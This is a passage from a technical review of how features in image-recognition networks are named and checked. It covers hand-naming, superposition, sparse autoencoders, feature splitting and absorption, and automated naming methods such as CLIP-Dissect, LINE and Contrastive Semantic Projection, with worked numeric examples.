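Olah and colleagues base their views on "thousands of hours" of studying individual neurons. Other approaches take less time per example but require many examples. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues had each annotator consider 1,502 maps for 12 species. At the same rate, all 200 species in the dataset would produce about 25,000 maps. In the crowdsourced study, a batch of ten images took a worker 28 minutes on average, and three workers did each batch. Balayn and colleagues found 300 images sufficient, and at this rate those would take about 42 hours of work for one classifier.

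One way to reduce the work is to study a single unit carefully and extend the result to similar units. The hand-sorting covered only unit 379, but *Curve Detectors* argues that the main ideas apply to the other curve detectors in the same layer. The rotation experiments support this for curves. The same extension would be harder to justify for a unit that responds to wings, unless the network also had a set of units for wings seen from different angles.

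### Features that are easy to name

People may also favour features they already have a word for. Balayn and colleagues, for example, had to interpret ACE's groups before comparing them with their own results. One group contained grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark's stomach, so the concept could have been "grey" or "shark". They kept only groups in which at least 5 of 10 pieces showed a recognisable concept. This was reasonable for their comparison, but a reader who sees only the named groups will think the network is easier to understand than it is.

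The unnamed maps in the bird study give a rough idea of how much such a list can leave out. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues suggest that one strong feature usually dominates a decision, and that most unnamed ones are too weak to show a recognisable concept. But they had already removed the least important features, so the unnamed 20 to 40 percent still contributed to the evidence for a species. They also see the unnamed maps as possible warnings, since a classifier that relies on the edge of a picture may fail on other photographs.

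Olah and colleagues reply that a feature without an obvious name may only need more study. They were at first confused by units that respond to coarse patterns on one side and fine detail on the other. These turned out to help find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. People can therefore learn to recognise concepts they didn't have before, but one example can't establish how often this happens, because researchers are less likely to write about features they gave up on.

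A measure proposed by Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, could help to estimate what the names leave out. Their completeness score is

(accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full network − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a network identifies 90 percent of aircraft correctly, guessing achieves 10 percent, and the features that people could name achieve 58 percent alone. The score is then 48/80, or 0.6, so a large part of the network's performance depends on information that the named features don't capture.

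Yeh and colleagues also showed that agreement between people cannot replace this check. They made pictures with 15 possible shapes, only five of which determined the right answers, and used several methods to extract five concepts from a network trained on the pictures. People then looked at ten example images per concept and chose the shape they had in common. With ACE, they agreed on 4.6 of the 5 concepts on average, but their answers included only 3 of the 5 relevant shapes. ACE had failed to extract the other two, so more careful naming could not have recovered them.

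### Looking beyond the strongest examples

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 show clocks, so someone who looked only at these could call it a clock detector. *Curve Detectors* traces each activation back to the units in the previous layer that caused it, which shows that unit 379 is responding to the clock's curved rim. Similarly, people could mistake a feature for a wing detector if its strongest photographs all show aircraft wings but it responds to long straight edges.

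Unit 379 is active at only 11 percent of positions, and most of those activations are weak. Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that activate it weakly. If all activations count equally, the name "curve detector" describes only a small fraction of the unit's behaviour.

*Curve Detectors* argues that strong activations matter more because they have a larger effect on later layers, so it weights each activation by its size. Suppose a unit has an activation of 100 on one image, which shows a curve, and an activation of 5 on each of ten others, two of which show curves. Curves then make up 3 of the 11 images that activate the unit, or 27 percent, but they account for 110 of the total activation of 150, or 73 percent. For the real unit, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent by this weighted measure.

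*Curve Detectors* attributes the remaining 45 percent to noise and labelling errors, since tracing the causes revealed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated. He had also found faint curves hard to judge, because he began to see afterimages after viewing hundreds of images. The explanation is plausible but partly circular. The tracing shows which earlier units contributed, and many of those are themselves curve detectors, so the result will tend to look like a curve. The artificial drawings are better evidence, because the researchers knew exactly what each one contained. Simple curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. But tiny changes to a drawing could alter the activation dramatically, so even a well-supported name doesn't predict every response.

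### Hand-naming in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still name features by hand, but usually only a small selection of them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents CRAFT's three most important concepts for each of six classes as image crops and feature visualisations, which the viewer must interpret. In Sharma's 2026 aircraft study, inspection by eye covered only a small share of the dictionary. At five minutes per entry, all 8,192 entries would have taken about 680 hours, which is a strong reason to let a program propose the names.

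Sharma based the description of feature 3892 on the patches that activated it most strongly, all of which showed Boeing 747s. Testing whether the description also fits weaker activations would require looking at patches from the middle of the range, which might show the wings or engines of other aircraft, or something else.

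## When one concept corresponds to many features

Sharma's 8,192 dictionary entries came from a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer with 768 units. Researchers build such large dictionaries because single units often respond to several unrelated things. But with ten times as many features as units, the concept "wing" may be split across five features, each covering some wings or some part of a wing.

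### More features than units

The usual explanation for units that respond to unrelated things is *superposition*. On this view, a network represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that partly overlap. Suppose a layer with two units represents wings, trees and dogs with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer computes the weighted sum along each direction and replaces negative results with zero.

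| Picture contains | Activations | "Wing" | "Tree" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wing and tree | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wing, tree and dog | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer reproduces a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but two features together come out at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if the features seldom occur together. Neither unit has a simple name. The second, for example, rises with trees and falls with dogs.

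Some units that seem to have several meanings may have only one. The InceptionV1 unit that responds to cats and the fronts of cars is a standard example of a unit with several meanings, but Cammarata argued in 2026 that it detects a shape they share. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that whether a unit has several meanings depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. A person with a word for the shared shape would say that this unit has one meaning.

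### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to recover the overlapping directions. It is a small network that reproduces a layer's activations x after passing them through a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero:

z = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc
a = Act(z)
x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each entry in the list is called a *latent*, and the encoder, W_enc, computes a score for each one. The function Act sets most of these scores to zero, and the resulting values are the latents' activations, a. The decoder, W_dec, holds one direction per latent. It multiplies each direction by that latent's activation and adds the results, so that x̂ approximates x. The b terms are learned constants.

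There are two common sparsity rules. With ReLU, negative scores become zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ a_i

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Top-K keeps only the k largest scores, so the loss needs only the first term. A Top-K latent can therefore be inactive on a wing only because k others had higher scores. Neither loss refers to human concepts, so any match between a latent and "wing" is a by-product of reconstructing activations from few latents.

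*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper on models such as CLIP and DINOv2, applies the method to image patches. It trains the SAE on the activation vectors of randomly chosen patches from one layer of a vision transformer. For an image with 14 by 14 patches, each latent has an activation map of 196 values. A researcher can select a few patches on a wing and use the latents to find similar patches in other images. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses a ReLU SAE in the same way to help label the body traits of organisms.

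But a patch token also contains information from the rest of the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that interpreting a latent from the patches where it activates most strongly works well only if the feature is confined to one place, and reports features that are not. A latent may activate most strongly on wing patches because of something elsewhere in the image.

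### Whether people find the new features clearer

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested whether people find directions easier to understand than units. They took 80 units from a ResNet-50. For each unit, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most, used CRAFT to split the activations into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Because the directions came from CRAFT's matrix factorisation rather than an SAE, the result applies to SAE features only insofar as the two methods find similar features.

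Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature and nine that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. Of the 560 people recruited, 393 passed the attention checks.

| Experiment | Correct with directions | Correct with single units |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Photographs, with similar objects in both groups | 85.1% | 76.2% |
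| Photographs and synthesised images | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The second experiment was meant to stop people from solving the task by recognising the kind of object. If the pictures that activate a feature strongly all show fish and those that activate it weakly show dogs, a participant can pick the fish without knowing what the feature responds to. The two sets of pictures were only partly matched for kind of object. In all three experiments, the advantage of directions grew in deeper layers.

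Setting a direction to zero also lowered the network's class score more than setting a unit to zero, except in the first block of layers. But a direction draws on many units, so removing it may remove more of the activation. Colin and colleagues also caution that they measured only whether the pictures looked alike to people, which doesn't show that people understood the feature.

### Splitting and absorption

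A dictionary has no natural size, and its size affects how finely it divides concepts. A small dictionary may have a single latent for wings, while a larger one may have separate latents for leading edges, wings against the sky and birds' wings. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a simple model in which a parent latent has direction d and activation z. Its children share that direction, but each is active on a different share of the inputs. On any input, the one active child contributes z × d, as the parent did, so the reconstruction is unchanged. However, no single child is active for all wings.

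Splitting can help when a word is ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". Separate latents for birds' wings and airplanes' wings would be just as useful, but if a latent represented only the leading edges of wings, other latents would have to represent the rest.

In *feature absorption*, a general latent fails to activate on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent activates instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains why training leads to this. Let w₁ be the direction for "wing" and w₂ a perpendicular direction for whatever is peculiar to birds' wings, both of length 1. An airplane's wing produces the activation w₁, and a bird's wing produces w₁ + w₂. If each direction has its own latent, reconstructing a bird's wing requires both at strength 1, which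 adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. If the second latent instead uses the direction (w₁ + w₂)/√2, that latent alone can reconstruct the bird's wing equally well at strength √2, which adds only 1.41. The "wing" latent is then active on airplanes' wings but not on birds' wings, and someone who inspects only its strongest examples will not notice the gap.

The best measurements of absorption come from language models, where researchers test whether latents detect a word's first letter. They train a linear classifier to find the direction for "starts with S", pick the latents that best detect the letter, and count the cases those latents miss. Average absorption rates reach about 0.35 and rise with the dictionary's size and sparsity. To measure splitting, *Tree SAE* (2026) follows an earlier convention and checks whether adding another latent raises the F₁ score for detecting the letter by more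 than 0.03.

Spelling is a good test for absorption because everyone agrees which words start with S. People can disagree about where a wing begins, so if a "wing" latent doesn't activate on the fairing, a narrower latent may have absorbed that case, or the "wing" latent's boundary may be further out than the annotator's.

Even with letters, absorption is often less tidy than in the model. In one dictionary that Zhang and colleagues examined, the latent for S missed 682 pieces of text beginning with that letter. A latent for "st" was active on 306 of them, but also on "estanding", which does not start with S. Nearly all the absorbing latents were also active on text that didn't start with the relevant letter, so they overlapped with the general latent instead of fitting inside it.

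In vision, the evidence is more descriptive. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that SAEs often split one concept over several latents, leave holes in its activation map and use different latents for neighbouring patches of the same region. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which treats the concepts in each patch as independent of those in neighbouring patches. On a wing, one patch might activate a "wing against sky" latent and the next a "painted metal" latent. A mask made from either latent would then have holes and a low IoU, even if the two together outlined the wing well.

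### Features that change between training runs

The dictionary an SAE learns depends partly on the random seed, as *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* found. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) measured this by pairing each latent from one run with a latent from another to maximize the pairs' average cosine similarity. The average was only about 0.5 for a Top-K SAE trained on more than 250 million DINOv2 tokens.

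One-to-one pairing may exaggerate the instability. If one run learns a single wing latent and another learns three child latents with the same direction, only one child can be paired with the parent. The other two must be paired with worse matches, even though the two dictionaries contain the same information about wings.

*Archetypal SAE* also proposed a variant with much more stable results, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the comparison. Both runs of the variant started from the same cluster centres, and therefore with identical dictionaries. The similarity of the dictionaries after training does not show that training would make different starting dictionaries converge.

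Longer training may not remove this instability either. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that it did not in language models, and that a latent could have a plausible explanation without reappearing in another run. Even a latent with a convincing set of wing photographs might therefore not reappear if the SAE were trained again. It is worth repeating the training before basing an explanation on one latent.

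### One wing concept and four latents

To keep track of such partial matches, researchers can put them in a table with one row per latent and one column per concept. Suppose annotators have marked 100 patches as wing, 20 of them on birds and 80 on airplanes. Four latents are active on the following numbers of patches:

| Latent | Wing | Fuselage | Neither | Total | Precision for "wing" | Recall for "wing" |
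|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading edge | 27 | 0 | 3 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Wing against sky | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Bird's wing | 19 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Metal skin | 24 | 36 | 0 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

*Precision* is the share of a latent's active patches that show a wing, and *recall* is the share of wing patches on which it is active. F₁ combines them:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

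A one-to-one assignment that maximises total overlap matches "wing" to the wing-against-sky latent and "fuselage" to the metal-skin latent. The leading-edge and bird's-wing latents get no concept, although they have the highest precision for "wing" in the table. The alternative is to count a patch as wing if any latent in a chosen group is active there. The leading-edge and wing-against-sky latents are both active on 12 wing patches and 2 other patches, so their union with the bird's-wing latent covers 27 + 40 − 12 + 19 = 74 wing patches and 3 + 10 − 2 + 1 = 12 others. If 18 of the metal-skin latent's wing patches are already among the 74, including that latent adds 6 wing patches and 36 fuselage patches.

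| Match for "wing" | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing against sky alone | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Union of the three wing latents | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Union of all four | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The union of three is clearly the best match, and one-to-one assignment would have missed it. Adding a latent to a union can never lower recall, so the rule for when to stop adding them has to be based on precision. The group also needs to be tested on new images, because a dictionary of 8,192 latents contains about 33.6 million pairs, and some of them will fit 100 labelled patches by chance.

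The best group also depends on what "wing" covers. If the researcher counts only airplane wings, the 19 correct patches from the bird's-wing latent become errors, and the precision of the three-latent union drops from 0.86 to 0.64. The same table can also hold soft labels, so a fairing patch that 60 percent of annotators call "wing" adds 0.6 to the "wing" column instead of 0 or 1.

### Concepts as sets of data points

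Zhang and colleagues put this kind of matching into a general framework. They define a concept as the set C of data points to which it applies, much like Freiesleben's extensional definition. A latent also defines a set, N_i, which contains the inputs that activate it. For a group M of latents they take the intersection,

θ_M = the inputs on which every latent in M is active

and distinguish three grades of success. The group *detects* C if θ_M includes all of C, whatever else it includes. It *separates* C if θ_M also excludes all the other data. It *approximates* C if θ_M also fits C closely in regions of activation space where there are no data, up to a permitted error. A group that only separates wings in the researcher's photographs may behave unpredictably on an aircraft unlike any of them.

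The framework gives exact conditions for these grades. Each ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the intersection of several is always convex. An intersection can therefore separate wings from other data only if none of the other data lie in the smallest convex region containing all the wings. In the earlier example with a single activation, birds' wings were at 0, airplanes' wings at 6 and pictures without wings at 3. Any intersection that includes 0 and 6 must also include 3, so it can't separate the wings. A union can separate them if, for example, one latent is active below 1.5 and another above 4.5. Unions help when the dictionary has split the concept, while intersections help when each latent is too broad.

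Zhang and colleagues tested intersections on ten ImageNet classes, using activations from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. For "tench", a kind of fish, the best single ReLU latent had an F₁ of 0.446, and the intersection of five had an F₁ of 0.768. When they left tench out of the SAE's training images, combinations of other latents still partly detected it. However, when they tested Top-K latents on these ten classes and five ratings of written reviews, a single latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15 concepts. The number of latents a concept needs therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

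The framework also shows why finding a latent for a concept and then naming that latent can lead to a different concept. In one illustration, three latents are active on all tigers, but one of them is also active on cars. A search for "tiger" will find that latent, even though its name should be "tiger or car". To test how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues matched each concept in a language model with the most selective latent that was active on at least 70 percent of its cases. When they went from the latents back to concepts, they recovered only 0.3 percent of the original concepts. For instance, the latent for the letter B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so "B near the start" was a closer description.

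People still have to decide which photographs belong to "wing", which other concepts are on the list, and whether 70 percent is enough. Because C is an ordinary set, a blended wing body is either in it or not. The framework measures precisely how well latents fit the boundary people have chosen.

### Concepts as interactions between parts

Another proposal defines concepts through the network's output and does not look for features inside the network at all. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, divide an input into parts and measure the effect that a set S of parts has only when all of them are visible:

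I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) u(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of parts in S, and u(T) is the network's score when only the parts in T are visible, minus its score when everything is masked. The formula is the *Harsanyi dividend* from game theory. Suppose that showing only the wing raises the airliner score by 1, showing only the engine raises it by 0.5, and showing both raises it by 3. The interaction between them is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which disappears if either part is masked.

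For any masked version of the picture, the interactions among the visible parts add up exactly to the change in score. This follows from the algebra and would hold even for an untrained network, so it isn't evidence that the interactions are concepts. Li and Zhang (2023) acknowledge this in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* and look for other evidence. Ten parts have 1,024 possible subsets, but typically only 20 to 80 noticeably affected the score for an input. Between 50 and 95 percent of the strong interactions in one network also appeared in another network trained for the same task, compared with under 5 percent for random sets.

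Ren and colleagues proved that interactions must be sparse if very large sets of parts have no effect of their own, and if the network becomes more confident as more of the picture is visible, without failing badly on masked pictures. A well-trained classifier may roughly meet these conditions, but they concern only the number of interactions, not their meaning, and Ren and colleagues deliberately leave cognitive questions aside.

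Li and Zhang marked the parts by hand. On 20 bird photographs, they used head, neck, throat, wing, tail, leg, belly and breast. They used so few because each added part doubles the number of subsets, which makes single pixels impractical. They note that the method also works without parts marked in advance, but some rule must still divide the picture. "Wing" was therefore an input to the bird analysis, not something found in the network. On an airliner, moving the fairing from "fuselage" to "wing" would change what gets masked and could change every interaction that involves either part.

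Networks may also ignore the parts. When Li and Zhang coloured all birds blue and all backgrounds red, interactions between several parts weakened, because colour was enough to solve the task.

### Checking whether the list of concepts is complete

Both proposals need a list of concepts or parts, and an important one may be missing. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for signs of this by comparing the directions of a concept bottleneck model with those of an SAE. They use a similarity measure that depends on the classification task:

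sim(q, d) = qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq × dᵀFd)

Here q is a direction for a listed concept and d is an SAE direction. The matrix F comes from a separate classifier that doesn't use concepts, and shows which changes in the activations affect that classifier's output on images that are hard to classify. Two directions are similar if moving the activations along them affects the output in similar ways.

*Frustration* means that three directions have contradictory relationships. Suppose two listed concepts have a similarity of 0.6, so they support the same answer, but an SAE direction has a similarity of 0.7 with one and −0.5 with the other. The product of the SAE direction's two similarities is −0.35, which is negative even though the listed concepts' similarity is positive, so the three are frustrated with a strength of 0.35. The method treats the strongest such contradiction as a sign that the list lacks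 a relevant concept.

In an image test, Parisini and colleagues trained models on CLIP's activations to tell gulls from terns. One model had the concepts "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape", and another also had "solid wing pattern". Frustration between the two shared concepts was higher in the model without the wing pattern (p = 0.0488). Ordinary cosine similarity, which does not take the task into account, did not reveal the difference. In 600 artificial datasets, frustration also made concept bottleneck models less accurate without making the task harder for an ordinary network.

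The evidence from images is thin, because it rests on one pair of bird groups, ten overlapping training sets and a p-value just under 0.05. The researchers also knew which concept they had removed. Without that knowledge, someone with a high frustration score would still have to inspect the SAE direction responsible and name it, and another training run might produce a different direction. A low score doesn't prove that the list of concepts is complete, because a missing concept unrelated to the listed ones would create no contradiction, however much the network relied on it.

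## Naming features automatically and checking the names

Researchers increasingly use programs to name the features in large dictionaries. A program returns a phrase even when no phrase fits the feature, so researchers need to test the names, though the tests can also be biased.

### From fixed lists to automated experiments

*Network Dissection* could name features only for concepts that had masks. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, works without masks. It uses CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors that lie close together when the two match. The program records a feature's activation on each photograph in a large unlabelled collection, and CLIP scores each photograph against every phrase on a list. The feature gets the phrase whose scores best follow its activations. For example, a feature is named "airplane wing" if it is strong on the photographs that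 CLIP scores highly for that phrase and weak on the rest. Someone still has to write the list of phrases, though it is easy to extend.

MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) writes its own descriptions. Its developers asked people to describe image regions that strongly activated units, and trained a captioning network on the answers. For a new unit, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

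log p(d | regions) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high for descriptions that fit the unit's most active regions. The second lowers the score of descriptions that would fit almost any region, such as "object". *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) criticises the results as often too specific to capture a broad concept.

MAIA (Shaham and colleagues, 2024) automates much of the routine for naming features by hand. A language model that can also process images uses tools to find strongly activating photographs, generate new images and edit existing ones. To test the name "wing", it could erase the wings from a photograph of an airliner and check whether the activation falls. More rounds of testing make the names more reliable but take more computation. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) therefore select the features that a task needs before naming any. On three of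 their six image datasets, 27 or fewer features reached 90 percent of the full selection's accuracy. They recommend that a person check even these few names, and they list verifying MAIA's names as an open problem.

### Three names for one feature

Whether a name seems right can depend on how researchers score it. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 1,000 photographs. Airplanes appear in 200 of the photographs, airplane wings in 120, and airplane wings against the sky in 40.

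| Name | Photographs showing it | Feature also active | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 200 | 96 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Wing | 120 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Wing against sky | 40 | 36 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The table follows Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat a name as a prediction of when the feature will be active. Recall is then the share of the feature's active photographs that show the concept, and precision is the share of the concept's photographs that activate the feature. (The two terms change places when the feature is treated as a detector of the concept, as in the earlier example with four latents.)

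"Airplane" has the highest recall and "wing against sky" the lowest, while precision gives the reverse order. "Wing" has the highest IoU, followed by "airplane". Researchers measure recall whenever they show people a feature's strongest photographs and ask whether a name fits. "Physical object" would score even higher than "airplane" on that test. Researchers measure precision when they collect pictures of a concept and count how many activate the feature. That count leaves out the 64 photographs that activate the feature but show no wing against the sky. IoU penalises both kinds of error.

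### Which metrics notice a wrong name

Oikarinen and colleagues applied two sanity checks to 18 metrics that score how well a concept matches a feature. Both checks start with a feature and its correct concept, which has a label of 1 or 0 for each input. The *missing labels test* removes a random half of the concept's positive labels, which imitates a name that is too specific. The *extra labels test* adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels roughly doubles, which imitates a name that is too general. The score should fall in both tests.

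A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 percent of features in both tests, on real image and language networks as well as on simulated features that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives the results on real networks for 12 of the metrics. Its fourth column comes from a separate test on features whose correct names are known, such as the output units of a classifier. In that column, 1 means every correct name scored above every incorrect one, and guessing would give about 0.

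| Metric | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Known names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 | Fail |
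| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 | Pass |
| F₁ | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 | Pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 | Pass |

AUC is the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. The positives are the feature's active inputs in ordinary AUC and the concept's inputs in inverse AUC. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Balanced accuracy, its inverse and two versions of rank correlation also failed. Two metrics gave mixed results, including the weighted mutual information that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect rely on.

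Most failures occur because concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 photographs and a feature matches it perfectly, the accuracy of the name is 1. Removing the concept's label from five of those photographs creates five errors, which lowers the accuracy only to 0.9995, too small a drop to count. The mean activation difference, which is the average activation on the concept's inputs minus the average on all other inputs, fails for a similar reason. A random half of the wing photographs has about the same average activation as all of them, and a few unlabelled wings hardly change the average of thousands of other pictures.

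The choice of sample also matters. Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs but failed on a "top-and-random" sample, in which half the inputs were among those that activated the feature most strongly. Top-and-random sampling makes correlation behave more like recall.

Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues caution, for example, that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a feature's average activation. The tests also double or halve the number of labels, while a dispute about where wings end might change only a few. A metric could pass both tests, yet its score might barely change in such a dispute.

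### Testing a name with generated images

Free-form names create a practical problem, because no dataset has labels for every phrase a language model might produce. *CoSy* avoids the need for labels by generating pictures. It gives the proposed name to an image generator, runs the generated pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and compares the feature's activations on the two sets. One score is the inverse AUC, here the share of all pairs in which the generated picture activates the feature more than the control photograph does. The other is

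MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / (standard deviation on control images)

*CoSy* checked the procedure on the output units of image classifiers, where each unit's correct name is its class name. For ResNet18, a small convolutional network, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 and random names 0.47, so the procedure can distinguish a correct name from an unrelated one. The networks responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to photographs of the same class, but the ranges overlapped a great deal.

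It is much worse at distinguishing a correct name from one that is too narrow, since both of its scores failed the missing labels test. If generated pictures behaved like the photographs in the example with three names, 90 percent of those for "wing against sky" would activate the feature, compared with 67 percent for "wing", so the narrower name would score higher. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the problem to incomplete labels. Every generated picture counts as showing the concept, but nobody has checked which control photographs also show it.

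### LINE: proposing and revising names

LINE uses generated pictures both to search for a feature's name and to test it. It needs only the feature's activations, not the network's weights. Zaigrajew and colleagues start with a scoreboard of ten names from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. A language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new name, and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The name's score is the feature's average activation on these pictures. The name and score go on the scoreboard and the cycle repeats, ten times by default. Finally, the language model proposes a more general name based on the three best. LINE returns the name with the highest score, along with the pictures and the full history.

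For one unit, the initial names included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop replaced these with "weightlifting", which scored higher. The summary step proposed "table-based exercise", which covered more of the initial names but scored lower, so "weightlifting" remained the answer.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect on 100 units in each of six networks. INVERT uses logical operators to combine labelled concepts, while Describe-and-Dissect captions cropped pictures and summarises the captions. The last row shows the correlation between a unit's activation on each photograph and the photograph's similarity to the unit's name, as measured by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

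| Average over all networks | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on *CoSy* | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| MAD on *CoSy* | 3.71 | 2.74 | 1.81 | 2.06 |
| Correlation | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

LINE does well on *CoSy* partly because it searches for names whose generated pictures strongly activate the unit, and *CoSy* gives high scores to such names. Both also used the same image generator. When the researchers gave LINE a different one, its *CoSy* scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

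The correlation test doesn't use generated pictures and is one of the metrics that passed the sanity checks. LINE came first or second on every network, but its lead over Describe-and-Dissect was small, and a bug had affected that method's results on vision transformers. All the correlations are close to zero, so even the best names predicted little about how activation varied from one photograph to the next.

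On average, a quarter of LINE's final names came from the language model rather than the ImageNet list, which suggests that fixed lists often lack the best name. For a few units, the researchers also edited the named object out of photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. In other cases the editing failed or left artefacts, so it was unclear whether the name was wrong.

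Searching for the highest average activation probably favours narrow names. In the example with three names, LINE would choose "wing against sky". The summary step can suggest "wing", but LINE would choose this broader name only if its pictures activated the feature more strongly on average. LINE may also explore just one meaning of a unit that has several.

### Contrastive Semantic Projection: using near misses

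If nearly all the pictures that activate a feature show wings against the sky, a naming program may call the feature "sky". In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) add similar-looking pictures that activate the feature only weakly. For each of the 30 photographs that activate the feature most strongly, their program uses CLIP to find the most similar photograph whose activation is below the feature's average.

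These pairs help in two places. The program can show both sets to a vision-language model and ask what is present in the first but absent from the second, which yields candidate names. It then uses the pairs again to choose among the candidates. If p is the CLIP vector of a strong photograph and n that of its weak counterpart, both of length 1, the adjusted vector is

v = p − γ (p · n) n

Setting γ to 1 removes everything in p that points in the direction of n, and a smaller γ removes less. The program adds up the adjusted vectors, weighted by activation, and selects the name whose text vector fits the sum best.

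In a simplified space with one axis for "wing" and one for "sky", a strong photograph might have the vector (0.6, 0.8), and its weak counterpart, an empty sky, might have (0, 1).

| | Adjusted vector | Score for "wing" | Score for "sky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast (γ = 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Partial (γ = 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Full (γ = 1) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |

Something similar happened with a real feature. Nearly all the photographs that activated it most strongly showed spiders, and other methods named it "spider" or "garden spider", although pictures of spiders hardly activated it. Given the contrasting pictures of spiders and insects without webs, the method named it "spider web".

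The gains across many features were modest. Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 features in each of two convolutional networks and two sparse autoencoders. They mainly measured how strongly each feature responded, on average, to generated pictures of its name, as a percentage of its highest activation on real photographs. With γ at 1 and the additional candidate names, this score ranged from 35 to 62 percent. Averaged over all conditions, the method scored 6 percent higher than CLIP-Dissect in relative terms. On correlation with real photographs, the method came second with 25.7 percent, behind 28.3 percent for Linear Explanations, which fits names to the whole range of activations. The method therefore seems better at finding names whose pictures strongly activate a feature than at describing everything the feature responds to.

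Contrast can also remove too much. One feature responded to elephants, and its contrasting pictures showed other animals in the same surroundings. Full subtraction suppressed what the animals had in common and led to the name "elephant tree", a plant. Halving γ gave "african elephant". In a test on skin photographs, the strong and weak sets had an average similarity of 0.96. Full subtraction leaves only 28 percent of the original length when two vectors are that similar. A γ of 0.5 worked better in this test, but the researchers have no general rule for choosing γ.

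The name chosen for a wing feature depends on which related images without visible wings the collection contains. Pictures of empty sky would rule out "sky", and pictures of airplanes with hidden wings would rule out "airplane". Concept activation vectors depend on the choice of negative examples in the same way.

### CFM: names that take the parent into account

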